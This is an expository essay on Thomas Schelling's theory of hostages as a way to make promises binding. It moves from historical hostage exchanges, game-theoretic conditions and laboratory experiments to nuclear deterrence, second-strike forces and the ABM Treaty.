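# Mutual hostages: Schelling on making promises enforceable through reciprocal vulnerability

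## Schelling's account of promises and hostages

Parties who distrust each other and have no court above them have long exchanged hostages to make agreements hold. Each side hands over something it would hate to lose, traditionally a member of the ruler's family, and the other side keeps it unharmed for as long as the agreement lasts. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) brought the practice into modern theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He remarked that modern students of international affairs tend to equate peace with trust and good faith, and that where these are missing they might take advice from the underworld or from ancient despotisms. The ancients exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass to show it wasn't poisoned, and met in public places so that neither side could safely massacre the other. Schelling hoped that a theory of strategy could show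 when such devices succeed and help find modern equivalents, and he thought the nuclear "balance of terror" was already one.

Schelling developed these ideas by studying bargaining and later applied them to war. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir of 1993, he recalled that the central idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He saw that a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by restricting his own choices. After his doctoral exams at Harvard in 1948, he worked for the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe, first in Copenhagen and then in Paris (Schelling, 2005, *Autobiography*). He then reviewed foreign aid proposals for the White House, took a post at Yale in 1953, and from 1957 was associated with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on American nuclear strategy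 (Fontaine, 2024, *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*). He wrote most of the essays in *The Strategy of Conflict* at RAND, and in *Arms and Influence* (1966) he applied the same ideas to war and deterrence. In 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia, he led a group of Harvard professors who told Henry Kissinger that they would no longer advise the White House.

Schelling shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for improving the understanding of "conflict and cooperation through game-theory analysis" (Nobel Prize, *Thomas C. Schelling*). Although he wrote as a critic of game theory, he influenced it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, points out that most game theorists of the 1950s used models in which players could bind themselves to agreements. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to replace those models, credited Schelling with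 first showing how much depends on whether a player can make a firm commitment.

### The incentive to cheat

In Schelling's account, an agreement needs a promise whenever it leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. In one of his small games, two players choose at the same moment whether to keep an agreement. If both keep it, each gains 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by one point by cheating, whatever the other does, so two sensible players who cannot bind themselves both get 0, although both would prefer to keep the agreement and gain 1. To reach that outcome, both must promise. If they move in turn, only the second player needs to promise, because the first will already have performed and will be exposed.

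Schelling says an enforceable promise requires both an authority that can punish or coerce and a way to tell whether punishment is due. In his example of disarmament, even certain punishment would not enforce a promise to disarm if a country could break it without anyone noticing. Real states are in a weaker position to enforce promises, because the only punishment they can count on is whatever the injured party can inflict by itself when it denounces the agreement.

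People who cannot observe performance often base the bargain on something they can observe. A politician who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the voter voted, so he pays if he wins the election. A firm cannot measure a salesman's effort, so it pays him a commission on sales. Both arrangements work up to a point, but payment also depends partly on luck.

### The right to be sued

Textbooks list two legal privileges of corporations, the right to sue and the right to be sued. Schelling explains that the second is valuable because a firm that can be punished in court can make promises others will rely on, which lets it borrow and make contracts. A lender will not lend to a firm that can walk away from the loan, and nobody will sign a contract with a builder who has no assets to pay damages. When a suit arrives, the "right" looks like a liability, but without it the firm would never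 have got the business.

Some people are better off without that power. A voter in a secret ballot cannot prove how he voted, so he cannot sell his vote, and nobody can usefully threaten him into voting a particular way.

Schelling's starkest case is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly swear to keep quiet, and he would mean it at the time, because the alternative may be death. Once he is free, however, he gains nothing more by staying silent, and both men know it. They want the same bargain and may search desperately for a way to make it binding, but no court will enforce the prisoner's oath. His freedom to talk, normally an advantage, may therefore lead the kidnapper to kill him.

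Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to make himself open to blackmail. If he has ever done something whose disclosure would ruin him, he can confess it to the kidnapper. If he hasn't, he might commit such an act now, with the kidnapper watching. If he later informs on the kidnapper, the kidnapper can reveal the secret. This threat enforces the promise as a lawsuit would, provided that exposure would hurt the prisoner more than silence does. The kidnapper must also be able to tell whether the promise has been broken, and he probably can, since he is likely to find out if the prisoner informs on him.

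### Promises, threats and commitments

The word "commitment" covers more than promises. A commitment is any step that removes one's own later options, or makes them less attractive, so that others can predict what one will do, as when a general burns the bridge behind his army. A threat is a commitment to harm the other party if it acts against one's wishes. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can enforce or waive it.

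That last definition took Schelling some trouble, and he was never quite satisfied with it. A more natural idea is that a promise is a commitment the other party welcomes. He tested this on a game in which one player, Column, chooses first and the other, Row, replies. The payoffs are:

| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row replies top | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 4, Column 4 |
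| Row replies bottom | Row 1, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 0 |

If Row has made no commitment, Column goes left, Row's best reply is top, and Column gets 5. Row wants Column to go right, so Row threatens to answer left with bottom, which would cut Column's payoff to 1. The threat fails by itself because if Column goes right, Row's best reply is bottom, which gives Row 5 and Column 0, less than the 1 Column would get by going left. The threat works only if Row also promises to answer right with top. Column then gets 4 by going right and 1 by going left, so Column goes right and each player gets 4.

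The promise protects Column once Column has complied, but Column ends up with 4 instead of the 5 it would otherwise have had. If Column could refuse the promise in advance, it should, because the threat would then collapse. Whether the recipient welcomes a commitment is therefore a poor test of whether it is a promise. Defining a promise by who can enforce or release it works better, but Schelling noticed that this definition also fails when someone secures the same result by an irreversible act, which leaves nothing to release. He settled for calling threats and promises two aspects of one tactic of conditional self-commitment. The definition based on enforcement and release is still the useful one for hostages, because whoever holds the hostage can enforce the promise.

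Threats also depend on promises outside game theory. "One more step and I shoot" doesn't deter someone who expects to be shot anyway. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance that is just as believable. This is why governments offer amnesties to rebels they want to surrender, and why blackmailers have trouble persuading victims, who have no guarantee that the demands will stop if they pay. In a confrontation between armed states, the lack of an assurance can be disastrous because an enemy that expects to be attacked whatever it does has a reason to strike first.

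Schelling observes that a promise is costly when it succeeds and a threat when it fails. Someone who offers twice the reward needed must hand over all of it if the other side complies, while someone who threatens twice the harm needed doesn't have to carry out any of it if the other side gives in. This also makes promises hard to believe, because the maker has to keep them after the other party has performed, when he already has what he wanted.

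### Substitutes for a court

Schelling describes several ways to make promises hold when no court is available. The most familiar is repeated dealing. Two traders who expect to do business for years can trust each other with today's shipment, because cheating would gain one shipment and lose all the later ones. This works only if the future business is worth more than the immediate gain and each trader believes the other sees it that way. Schelling suggests that parties facing one large negotiation might first settle some minor matters for practice, so that each can show that it understands the value of good faith.

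People who have no long future together can sometimes divide their exchange into small parts. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Whoever pays first may find that the other keeps his million. If they pay in many small contributions, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither risks more than one contribution. Whoever pays last can still cheat, but he saves only the last contribution. The method works only when the thing being exchanged can be divided, so a kidnapper cannot use it to release a prisoner.

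A third device is to arrange the work so that neither party can finish it alone. Two treasure hunters might tear the map in half, or one partner might carry the gun and the other the ammunition. Schelling thought it could make sense to build this dependence into an agreement even where the task did not require it. But it binds people only until they have achieved the joint result. Once the treasure hunters have dug up the chest, holding half the map no longer protects either of them from the other.

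Parties can also remove the temptation to break their promise, as when two countries that have agreed not to use an island for military purposes destroy whatever made it useful. If the parties can find a third person they both trust, they can let that person hold the stakes.

Schelling does not rank these devices, but their requirements suggest that a hostage is the only one left when one party must take a single large step that it cannot divide or reverse, and the parties have no valuable future dealings, no unfinished joint task, no way to remove the temptation to break the promise and no trusted third party. The kidnapper's bargain meets all these conditions, and many bargains between hostile governments meet several of them.

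### Hostages given and hostages seized

A hostage here is something that one party, the giver, values and puts in the power of another, the holder, who can destroy or keep it if the giver breaks a promise. It need not be a person, as the prisoner's guilty secret shows, and it need not be worth anything to the holder or be moved. Schelling argued that a country that leaves its population undefended has made hostages of its people just as surely as if it had sent them abroad.

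Enforcing a promise requires the ability to detect a breach and the power to punish it. A hostage provides only the power to punish. A king who holds his rival's son, for example, can punish the rival for making a secret alliance against him only if he learns of it.

Most hostages in the news were seized rather than given as a pledge. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, discusses these hostages at length and treats them as the power to hurt "in its purest form". Genghis Khan drove captives, including women, children and old men, ahead of his army so that they would be the first to die if a town resisted. Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, was safe in the Acropolis with plenty of food until his besiegers caught the children his party was trying to smuggle out of the country. To get them back, the defenders agreed to leave Attica within five days.

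When a captor seizes a hostage, the hostage backs a demand. The captor and the victim had no prior bargain, and the victim complies to end a danger the captor created. A hostage handed over voluntarily backs a promise that the giver wants the other side to believe, and the giver agrees to this because the agreement is worth having. In both cases a frightened child may be held in a foreign camp, but only in the second does the arrangement make possible a bargain that both sides wanted.

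The line between coercion and promises is not perfectly clean, because hostages given up under duress can still secure a promise of future conduct. Caesar preferred to keep several hundred hostages from the less reliable tribes of Gaul, so that he could punish those tribes without mounting an expedition. When British aircraft bombed the villages of Arab tribesmen between the world wars to stop their raiding, the terms for ending the bombing included the surrender of hostages. Schelling interprets those hostages as partly a way to enforce the peace later without more bombing. He saw this as a general problem, because good behaviour takes time and a party that uses force to obtain it needs leverage that lasts after the force stops.

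During the Cold War, the United States kept divisions in Europe and a garrison in West Berlin that served as a tripwire. An attacker could not advance without killing Americans, and after losing thousands of soldiers, the US government could hardly stay out of the war. Schelling thought that one could probably call these troops hostages, and that if not, their wives and children, who lived there too, certainly qualified and may have been the more persuasive commitment. He extended the point to tourists, suggesting that an invader should avoid the peak season.

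But the troops have the opposite effect from a hostage that backs a promise to its holder. The prisoner's secret restrains him, because he will suffer if he breaks his word to the kidnapper. The garrison's exposure was supposed to make the United States *more* likely to act, by drawing it into a fight it might have preferred to avoid, so the troops backed a threat against the Soviet Union. They also supported an American promise to the allies, some of whom doubted that Washington would fight for them, but the Soviet Union, not the allies, had the power to destroy the garrison.

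### A hostage on one side only

The definition doesn't require both parties to give a hostage. Schelling's example is a narcotics ring that reportedly employed only addicts. He gives it only one sentence, but presumably an employee who informs on the ring or steals from it loses access to the drug. The employee has in effect given his next dose as a hostage. The ring has given him none in return, so he has no comparable hold over it if it decides to cheat him.

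The prisoner who confesses his secret is in the same position. He has secured his release, but the kidnapper can come back next year and ask for money. In a footnote, Schelling recalls John Collier's short story "Wet Saturday", in which a man stumbles on a murder and is forced at gunpoint to leave his fingerprints and other evidence against himself, so that he will not dare to talk. He complies and is badly cheated. Schelling thought the man should have insisted on arranging the evidence so that it also incriminated the actual murderer.

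## When a hostage makes a promise binding

### How large the hostage must be

A hostage makes a promise binding only if the giver would lose more by forfeiting the hostage than it could gain by cheating. In a version of the earlier agreement game with larger payoffs, each party gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A party gets 2 more by cheating than by keeping the agreement if its partner keeps it, and 1 more if its partner cheats, so without hostages both cheat and get 1 each.

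Now let each party first hand over something worth H to itself, which it gets back if it keeps the agreement and loses if it cheats. The payoffs to either party become:

| | Partner keeps the agreement | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 − H | 1 − H |

If the other side keeps the agreement, a party does better by keeping it too when H is more than 2. If the other side cheats, H only has to be more than 1. A hostage worth more than 2 therefore makes keeping the agreement the best choice whatever the other side does. Both parties then keep it, get 3 each, and get their hostages back.

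A hostage worth 1.5 changes the parties' incentives but is too small to make their promises binding. Each party would cheat a partner it expected to be faithful and be faithful to one it expected to cheat, so each would try to be the one that cheats. Schelling noticed that commitments in general have a threshold of this kind. If a penalty is too small to change what a player will do, it is only a loss he imposes on himself, so he avoids it.

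So far, every party that cheated has lost its hostage. If the holder punishes a breach only with probability q, because it may fail to notice or fail to act, the expected loss from cheating is q times H, which must exceed 2. H must therefore exceed 4 when q is 0.5, and 20 when q is 0.1. A larger hostage can make up for unreliable punishment, unless q is zero.

But a larger hostage is riskier to hand over, because the holder may punish a party that has done nothing wrong. Let e be the probability of that. Cheating now raises the risk of losing the hostage by only q − e, so (q − e) times H must exceed 2. The giver must also expect to do better than the 1 it would get without an agreement, so e times H must be less than 2. With q = 0.5 and e = 0.1, any hostage worth between 5 and 20 will work. If e rises to 0.25, none will, because the hostage would have to be worth both more than 8 and less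 than 8. In this example, hostages work only if the holder is more than twice as likely to punish a cheat as a faithful party. Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) reports a similar result from a more general model, in which the hostage can be too valuable only if the giver might lose it without having cheated.

A hostage makes a promise binding only if the giver would lose more by forfeiting it than by keeping the promise, and the holder knows this. The holder must also be able to detect a breach, and be able and willing to act on it. And the holder must gain so little from the hostage itself that it has no reason to seize the hostage when the promise has been kept.

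How easily a breach can be detected depends mostly on what the giver has promised, and choosing a better hostage does little to help. The American economist Oliver Williamson brought hostages into the study of business contracts in his article *Credible Commitments* (1983) and treated them more fully in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He noted that a firm can comply with the letter of a contract while holding back information or effort, and that its partner will find this costly to detect or prove. Hostages therefore suit promises that are easy to check, such as a promise to surrender a castle by a certain day.

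### The king's daughter

Schelling imagined a king who sends his daughter to his enemy's court as a hostage and cannot convince the enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. Schelling thought this was a main drawback of exchanging hostages, because neither side can observe what the other values. The king may love his daughter and intend to keep his word, but if the enemy doubts that he loves her, he has put her in danger and still has no agreement.

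A holder can also overestimate how well a hostage secures a promise. In a Norse myth that Friedman retells in *The Hostage Problem*, the gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir and promise to free him if he cannot break the fetter. Fenrir doesn't trust them, so he demands that the god Tyr put his right hand in the wolf's jaws. The fetter holds, the gods refuse to free him, and Fenrir bites off the hand. Fenrir could detect and punish the breach at once, but the gods wanted him bound more than they wanted Tyr to keep his hand. Tyr alone bore the loss, while all the gods gained from the binding. When the people who decide whether to break a promise won't suffer for it themselves, the holder has to judge how much they care about those who will.

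### King Stephen and John Marshal

During the English civil war of the twelfth century, a minor baron named John Marshal held Newbury Castle against King Stephen. He offered to surrender if no relieving army arrived within three days. Stephen agreed, took John's young son William as a hostage, and left with his army. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to do it, and William lived to become regent of England.

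Friedman thinks Stephen made Fenrir's mistake and overestimated how much John valued his son. But the story fits equally well if John loved William and guessed, correctly, that this king would not hang a child. In that case, H was large and q was close to zero. The remark about the hammer and anvil would have helped John either way, since a king has less reason to kill a boy whose father doesn't seem to care. The remark comes from a biography of William written decades later, so John may never have made it.

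John could not have relied on a general custom of mercy. The historian Weikert notes that medieval holders killed, starved and mutilated their hostages, and William came very close to being hanged, according to The History Jar's *Medieval hostages*.

Stephen's soft heart was only part of his difficulty, since killing William would not have won him the castle. Once the giver has broken the promise, punishing him benefits the holder only if it makes other people take the holder's next bargain more seriously. The holder therefore has almost no reason to be harsh unless he expects to make more such bargains. As Friedman points out, John might not have cheated Stephen if Stephen had been known as a man who would carry out the threat anyway.

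### A hostage the holder does not want

Using money as the hostage would settle the doubt about the king's daughter, because everyone knows roughly what money is worth. But it also tempts the holder to keep it. In Friedman's example, a merchant who has taken a deposit on a load of rice can keep the deposit and sell the rice to somebody else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son instead, he still has a strong reason to pay, but the merchant gains nothing by keeping the boy.

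Williamson discusses the same problem in trade between firms. A supplier that holds a customer's bond may contrive a breach or use a technicality to claim it, or may say it has bought expensive equipment for the order when it has bought much less. Even an honest supplier can use the gaps in any complex contract to haggle for more. Williamson therefore advises that a king who must send one of two equally loved daughters as a hostage should send the ugly one, because the enemy is less likely to want to keep her. Parisi (2017) uses this to distinguish a hostage from ordinary collateral, which is generally worth about as much to the lender as to the borrower.

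This advice makes Schelling's problem worse. Something with a known price is usually something the holder would like to have, and if only the giver values it, the holder has no price to check. An enemy who receives the plainer princess may wonder whether the king gave her up readily because he cares less about her.

Exchanging hostages gives each side a reason to return the one it holds. Suppose a hostage is worth 10 to its giver and 4 to its holder. A holder who has given nothing in return gains 4 by keeping it. If the holder has also given up a hostage that it values at 10, and the other side will keep that one in response, the holder gains 4 but loses 10. Each hostage then backs two promises, to honor the agreement and to return the other side's hostage. Between 771 and 256 BC, Chinese states exchanged "hostage sons", usually princes, on this principle (Forking Paths, *The Hannibal Directive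 and the Dark Politics of Hostages*).

King John of England held two Scottish princesses on the understanding that they would marry his sons. Weikert records that the marriages never took place. The Scottish king was still demanding them in 1220, and the sisters eventually married English nobles of lower rank than their father had bargained for. Holding the princesses may have restrained the Scots, but it did not make John keep his side of the agreement.

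Two firms can create hostages without handing anything over. Suppose a product costs 1 to make and sells for 2, and the buyer finds it is now worth slightly less than 2 to him. He will refuse delivery, even though the product is worth more than it costs to make. But if the two firms supply each other on the same terms, and refusing delivery would end trade in both directions, he will accept, because he would otherwise lose a profit of 1 on his own sales. Each firm keeps its own factory, which serves as the hostage because the firm built it to supply the other.

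Williamson used the idea of mutual hostages to reinterpret swaps between Canadian oil companies. Imperial supplied Shell in the Maritime provinces and received oil products from Shell in Montreal. Government investigators thought such swaps restricted competition. Williamson argued that they could also protect both companies' investments, because each would build a larger plant than it needed for its own customers and would suffer if the arrangement ended.

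### Destroying a forfeited hostage or handing it over

The parties must also decide what happens to a hostage after a breach. The holder may destroy it or keep it as compensation. Weesie and Raub analysed such rules in 1996 under the name "hostage institutions". Raub illustrates the difference with an employer who pays to train a new employee and fears that the employee will leave. The employee might sign a contract to repay part of the cost if he quits early, or he might buy a house near the office. Quitting would hurt him in both cases, but only the contract would compensate the employer. Buying the house may also show the employer that the employee expects to stay, because an employee who expects a better offer from another city has more to lose by buying one.

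In the prisoner's dilemma above, the rule doesn't change the temptation to cheat, since a cheat loses H either way. But it matters to the victim, who gets 0 if he must destroy the hostage. If he may keep it and it is worth 3 to him, he ends up as well off as if both had honored the agreement.

The choice matters more when honest people often forfeit their hostages. Williamson's model of a customer and a supplier is an example. With invented figures, the supplier spends 10 on equipment that has no other use, and will spend another 30 to make the product if the customer still wants it. The customer learns only later what the product is worth to him, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

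If the customer can cancel freely, the supplier must charge 50 to break even, and the customer gains 12.5 on average. He cancels whenever the product turns out to be worth less than 50 to him, although it would cost only 30 to make. If he posts a hostage worth 10, which the supplier keeps if he cancels, the supplier can charge 40. The customer then takes delivery whenever the product is worth more to him than the 30 it costs to make, and his average gain rises to 14.5. If the supplier has to destroy the hostage instead of keeping it, it must charge about 45.5, and the customer's average gain falls to 10.8, less than he would gain without a hostage.

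So the ugly princess is the right hostage when the main danger is a dishonest holder, and money is better when the main danger is bad luck. Raub similarly concludes that the hostage has to compensate the holder if an agreement can easily fail through nobody's fault, but that if such a failure is unlikely, it is enough that losing the hostage would hurt the giver.

### Experiments with hostages

Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, tested a mathematical model of hostage posting in several experiments. The model predicts that people will post hostages and cooperate if each step is in their interest at the time. The results supported this, and also suggested that people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. According to Raub, these and later experiments found that people trust much more readily when a forfeited hostage would compensate them for being cheated.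 The simple theory does not give compensation this much importance when cheating is the only risk, so participants may have wanted insurance against partners who would cheat even at a loss to themselves.

In *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) tested the kind of hostage that Schelling's kidnapper needed, a guilty secret. They recruited 186 students at the University of Bologna to play a game about a joint venture. Two players each decided whether to trust the other and enter the venture or stay out. If either stayed out, both got €4.50. If both entered, the computer picked one of them at random to control the proceeds. That player could share, which gave each €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other with a €1 loss.

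The students first played eight rounds. The 94 who chose to run off at least three times were labeled "hawks", and this label was their guilty secret. The other 92 were labeled "doves". In later rounds, with a new partner each time, some students played under a rule that let them punish a partner they knew was a hawk. The punishment cost the hawk €4 and the punisher €0.50. When two hawks knew each other's labels, each could also choose to punish only if the other did.

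When the computer revealed everyone's label, hawks paired with hawks cooperated 23% of the time without the punishment and 39% with it. When the students instead decided for themselves whether to reveal their labels, pairs of hawks who had both done so cooperated 10% of the time without the punishment and 67% with it. That 67% was close to the 75% among pairs of doves who had revealed their labels and played with the punishment (rates calculated from the regression results in Gambetta and Przepiorka).

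The increase from 23% to 39% is the better measure of the hostage's effect, because the hawks who revealed their labels by choice were a small group who may have understood the game better or been readier to cooperate. Most hawks hid their labels, and the share of decisions in which hawks revealed themselves fell from 44% to 22% when punishment was possible.

The numbers also fit the condition on q and H. A player who ran off gained €2 more than one who shared, and being punished cost him €4, so the threat could deter a selfish player only if he thought his partner was more than 50% likely to carry it out. But a selfish partner would never punish, because doing so cost him €0.50 and gained him nothing. The hawks who cooperated must have expected their partners to punish out of spite, or had some scruples of their own.

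The experiments show that people can use hostages to cooperate, even when they have only just learned the rules. But the experiments provide little evidence of how well hostages would restrain a government. The students knew every payoff, and the computer reported every breach and carried out the punishment on request. Governments dispute what the other side values and whether it has broken its word. A student also risked only a few euros of his own, while a government risks other people's lives and may value them differently than those people do.

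Secrets are also weak hostages between states. Outside the laboratory, a guilty secret works because the holder loses little by denouncing the other party, whom the police or some other authority will then punish. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that such secrets are useless among parties whom no authority can punish. A government that holds a hostage from another government usually has to carry out the punishment itself, as Stephen would have had to.

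## Nuclear deterrence as an exchange of hostages

A government with nuclear weapons can punish a broken promise from thousands of miles away, without a court. Schelling wanted to use this threat to enforce a promise not to strike first. In the late 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a surprise attack by the other, and that fear gave each a reason to attack first. Neither could reassure the other with a promise alone, because a government that broke its promise might destroy the only party able to punish it.

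### From the kindergarten to the balance of terror

Schelling imagined a "junior year abroad" for five-year-olds. Every American child would attend kindergarten in Russia, in American schools that existed only to hold hostages, and each new class would arrive before the old one left. Schelling saw no chance that the United States would then start a nuclear war against Russia, but he was less sure that the Russians would believe this. He expected a matching programme for Russian children to work even less well, because the Soviet government, like the king who sent his daughter, could hardly prove how much it cared about them.

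Children left undefended at home are as surely in a rival's power as children sent abroad as hostages. Schelling described the "balance of terror", provided it was stable, as "a total exchange of all conceivable hostages", since each side could destroy the other's people in reply to an attack and neither could prevent it.

Schelling treated the two arrangements as logically identical, but only one punishes an attack automatically. An American attack on Russia would itself kill the children in the Russian kindergartens, whereas children in Chicago would die only if Soviet weapons survived the attack and somebody then chose to fire them. Keeping the hostages at home therefore leaves doubt about whether the holder could still punish a breach and whether it would want to. Schelling's chapter on surprise attack is mostly about the holder's ability to punish.

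### Exposed people and safe weapons

Two gunfighters in a western can each kill the other, but the one who draws first lives, so both have a reason to draw. If each were certain to live long enough to shoot back accurately, drawing first would gain nothing. Schelling called the balance of terror stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. Each side therefore needs a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used in reply. Each side's people must also remain exposed to the other's weapons.

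This contradicts ordinary judgments about weapons. Schelling saw little comfort in an air defence that had an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb, whereas one that saved a good part of the bomber force could deter the attack. He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving. An accurate missile gives its owner a reason to strike first because it can destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, while a missile too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city gives no such reason. A weapon left in the open also gives its owner a reason to strike first, since the owner must use it early or lose it, and the other side knows this.

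In Schelling's example, a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one target. On average, half the targets survive if the attacker fires one missile at each, a quarter survive if it fires two, and an eighth survive if it fires three.

| Missiles under attack | Shots at each target | Attacking missiles | Average survivors |
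|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 100 |
| 800 | 3 | 2,400 | 100 |

To leave the other side with fewer than 100 missiles, an attacker must fire slightly more than 200 at a force of 200, or slightly more than 2,400 at a force of 800. So if both sides have 200, either can almost disarm the other, but if both have 800, an attacker needs three times what it has. A treaty that allows many missiles may therefore be safer than one that allows few. It is also harder to cheat on, because a country would have to hide more than 1,600 extra missiles to break out of a limit of 800, but only a handful to break out of a limit of 200.

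The result depends on Schelling's assumption that the attacker fires everything at once or cannot see which targets it has already hit. If it could check after each salvo and fire only at the surviving targets, it would need about 1,400 missiles instead of 2,400. Schelling also assumed that each missile attacks one target, but in the 1970s both sides began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. With ten warheads per missile, and the same even odds that each warhead destroys its target, 240 missiles could destroy as many targets as 2,400 single-warhead ones. A country with 800 missiles could then disarm an equal rival and keep 560 in reserve. Schelling had warned that his example was too specialized to be a strong argument for arms races.

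Missile submarines came closest to what Schelling wanted. A submarine that nobody can find can still strike after an enemy attack, so it doesn't have to strike first. Schelling concluded that Americans should be glad if the Soviet Union had such submarines too, because a rival that feels safe is less likely to attack in a panic. The US Navy still had to search hard for a method of detecting submarines, in case the Soviets found one first, while hoping that no such method existed.

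On this view, partial disarmament could be worse than none, because a ban on the most horrifying weapons might remove the ones that made a first strike hopeless. Schelling suggested that negotiators start with exposed weapons that tempt both sides to shoot early. Inspection could also do harm, because inspectors who can locate every missile also show the enemy where to aim. He recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilized a large share of America's B-36 bombers. It did little harm for the Soviets to know that such things happened, but it would have been dangerous for them to know when the bombers were grounded.

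In a footnote, Schelling limited the argument to the danger of a major surprise attack. Limited wars, mischief by a third country and smaller reprisals raise other questions. If both sides' forces are safe, for example, a threat to answer an invasion of a third country with all-out nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicide. He thought limited nuclear reprisals might then be a more credible threat, though he admitted they could still end in total destruction.

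### Why intact cities were worth more

"The Diplomacy of Violence", in *Arms and Influence*, also argues that the power to hurt works best while it is held in reserve. Killing a hundred million Soviet citizens would do nothing to stop a Soviet attack, especially if the killing came afterwards; only the prospect of it could influence anyone.

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, applied a similar idea to war itself in a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962. He said that if nuclear war came, the main targets should be the enemy's forces, not its civilians, which would give the enemy a strong incentive to spare American cities. Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic, noisy* (2026) includes Schelling's discussion of the speech. Schelling argued that if a city could be destroyed just as easily twelve or forty-eight hours later, destroying it at once would throw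 away the main means of bringing the enemy to terms. He found the same idea in Thucydides, where King Archidamus of Sparta advises treating the enemy's land as a hostage that is more valuable the better it is looked after.

Sparing cities and attacking missiles are separate ideas, however, and Schelling saw that they could conflict. An attack on missiles would be noisy and confusing. It might cut the enemy's leaders off from their own forces, or push them to fire at cities before they lost the means. Some analysts objected that the strategy suited only the stronger side, yet needed the weaker side to cooperate. The strategy also conflicted with the conditions for stability in peacetime, since it required accurate weapons, which threaten the other side's second-strike force.

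### The treaty against defences

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territories against missiles. Each country could have two sites with 100 interceptors at each site, one around its capital and one around a missile field. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. In The Irish Times' *Schelling Helped Stop the Cold War Turning Very Hot*, Thomas Wright traces the treaty to Schelling's rule that weapons that can hurt only people are defensive, while weapons that can destroy other weapons make war more likely. Cost and doubts about whether interceptors would work also mattered.

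A modest missile defence can be dangerous because it helps a country most when that country strikes first. Suppose each side has 400 missiles, 100 arriving missiles are enough to deter, and one side builds a defence that can stop 150. If its rival attacks with all 400, 250 get through and the defence saves very little. But if the side with the defence strikes first with all 400, it destroys about 200 on the ground and stops 150 of the rest, so only 50 arrive, too few to deter. Interceptors around a missile field have the opposite effect, because they protect the force that would retaliate. The ABM Treaty allowed some of these.

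The promise was also fairly easy to check. A national missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build and are visible to satellites. American satellites spotted one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

### Retaliating after deterrence has failed

King Stephen could have hoped that hanging William would help him in his next siege, but after a nuclear war there might be no future bargains in which having carried out a threat would help. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, makes this problem central to the case against "mutual assured destruction", the policy of deterring attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's society. Once a government has to carry out that threat, doing so achieves nothing except killing innocent civilians. In Amadae's account, Jimmy Carter had particular difficulty with this policy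 because nobody could believe that such a scrupulous president would give the order.

But when the hostage is an entire country, even a small chance of retaliation can outweigh anything a first strike might gain. Leaders may retaliate even when it serves no useful purpose, and *The Diplomacy of Violence* lists revenge among the few satisfactions of war. They can also pretend to have no choice. Wright writes in The Irish Times that in 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned an American diplomat that if tanks moved on Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and that his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically".

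A fully automatic response would make punishment more certain, but it would also increase the risk that a false alarm would kill millions of people whose government had kept its promise. A secure second-strike force reduces this danger because a government whose weapons can survive an attack has time to check whether one has happened.

American planners also tried to make the threat more believable by making it smaller. In January 1974 President Nixon signed a directive calling for limited nuclear options that would leave some valuable targets intact, so that the threat to them could influence the enemy. Carter's Presidential Directive 59 of 1980 went further and prepared for a long nuclear war that the United States would try to win. Amadae argues that the logic of the prisoner's dilemma drove this change, since each player in that game would cheat if it could. Yet Amadae also accepts that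 secure forces on both sides had already removed the dilemma, as a large enough hostage does. The change seems better explained by doubt that anyone would carry out the punishment.

### Knowing what the other side values

General Lee Butler, who once commanded America's strategic nuclear forces, became a fierce critic of deterrence. *The Extortionist's Doctrine* (Scarry, 2024) sets out eight flaws he found in it. One is that deterrence requires each side to understand how the other thinks. Butler, who described the Cold War as "a dialogue of the blind with the deaf", said that in his experience neither side did.

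American planners had defined assured destruction partly as the ability to kill a third of the Soviet population. Soviet leaders might have cared more about their own power than about their people, so the plans of the 1970s also threatened the leadership and whatever the country would need to recover. The people who would decide on war were more certain to value these hostages, but the new threats also alarmed them. After the Soviet Union broke up, interviewers asked 22 of its top military figures why they had feared an American first strike. Scarry reports that their reasons included accurate missiles with many warheads and Directive 59, which they took for a plan to kill the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack.

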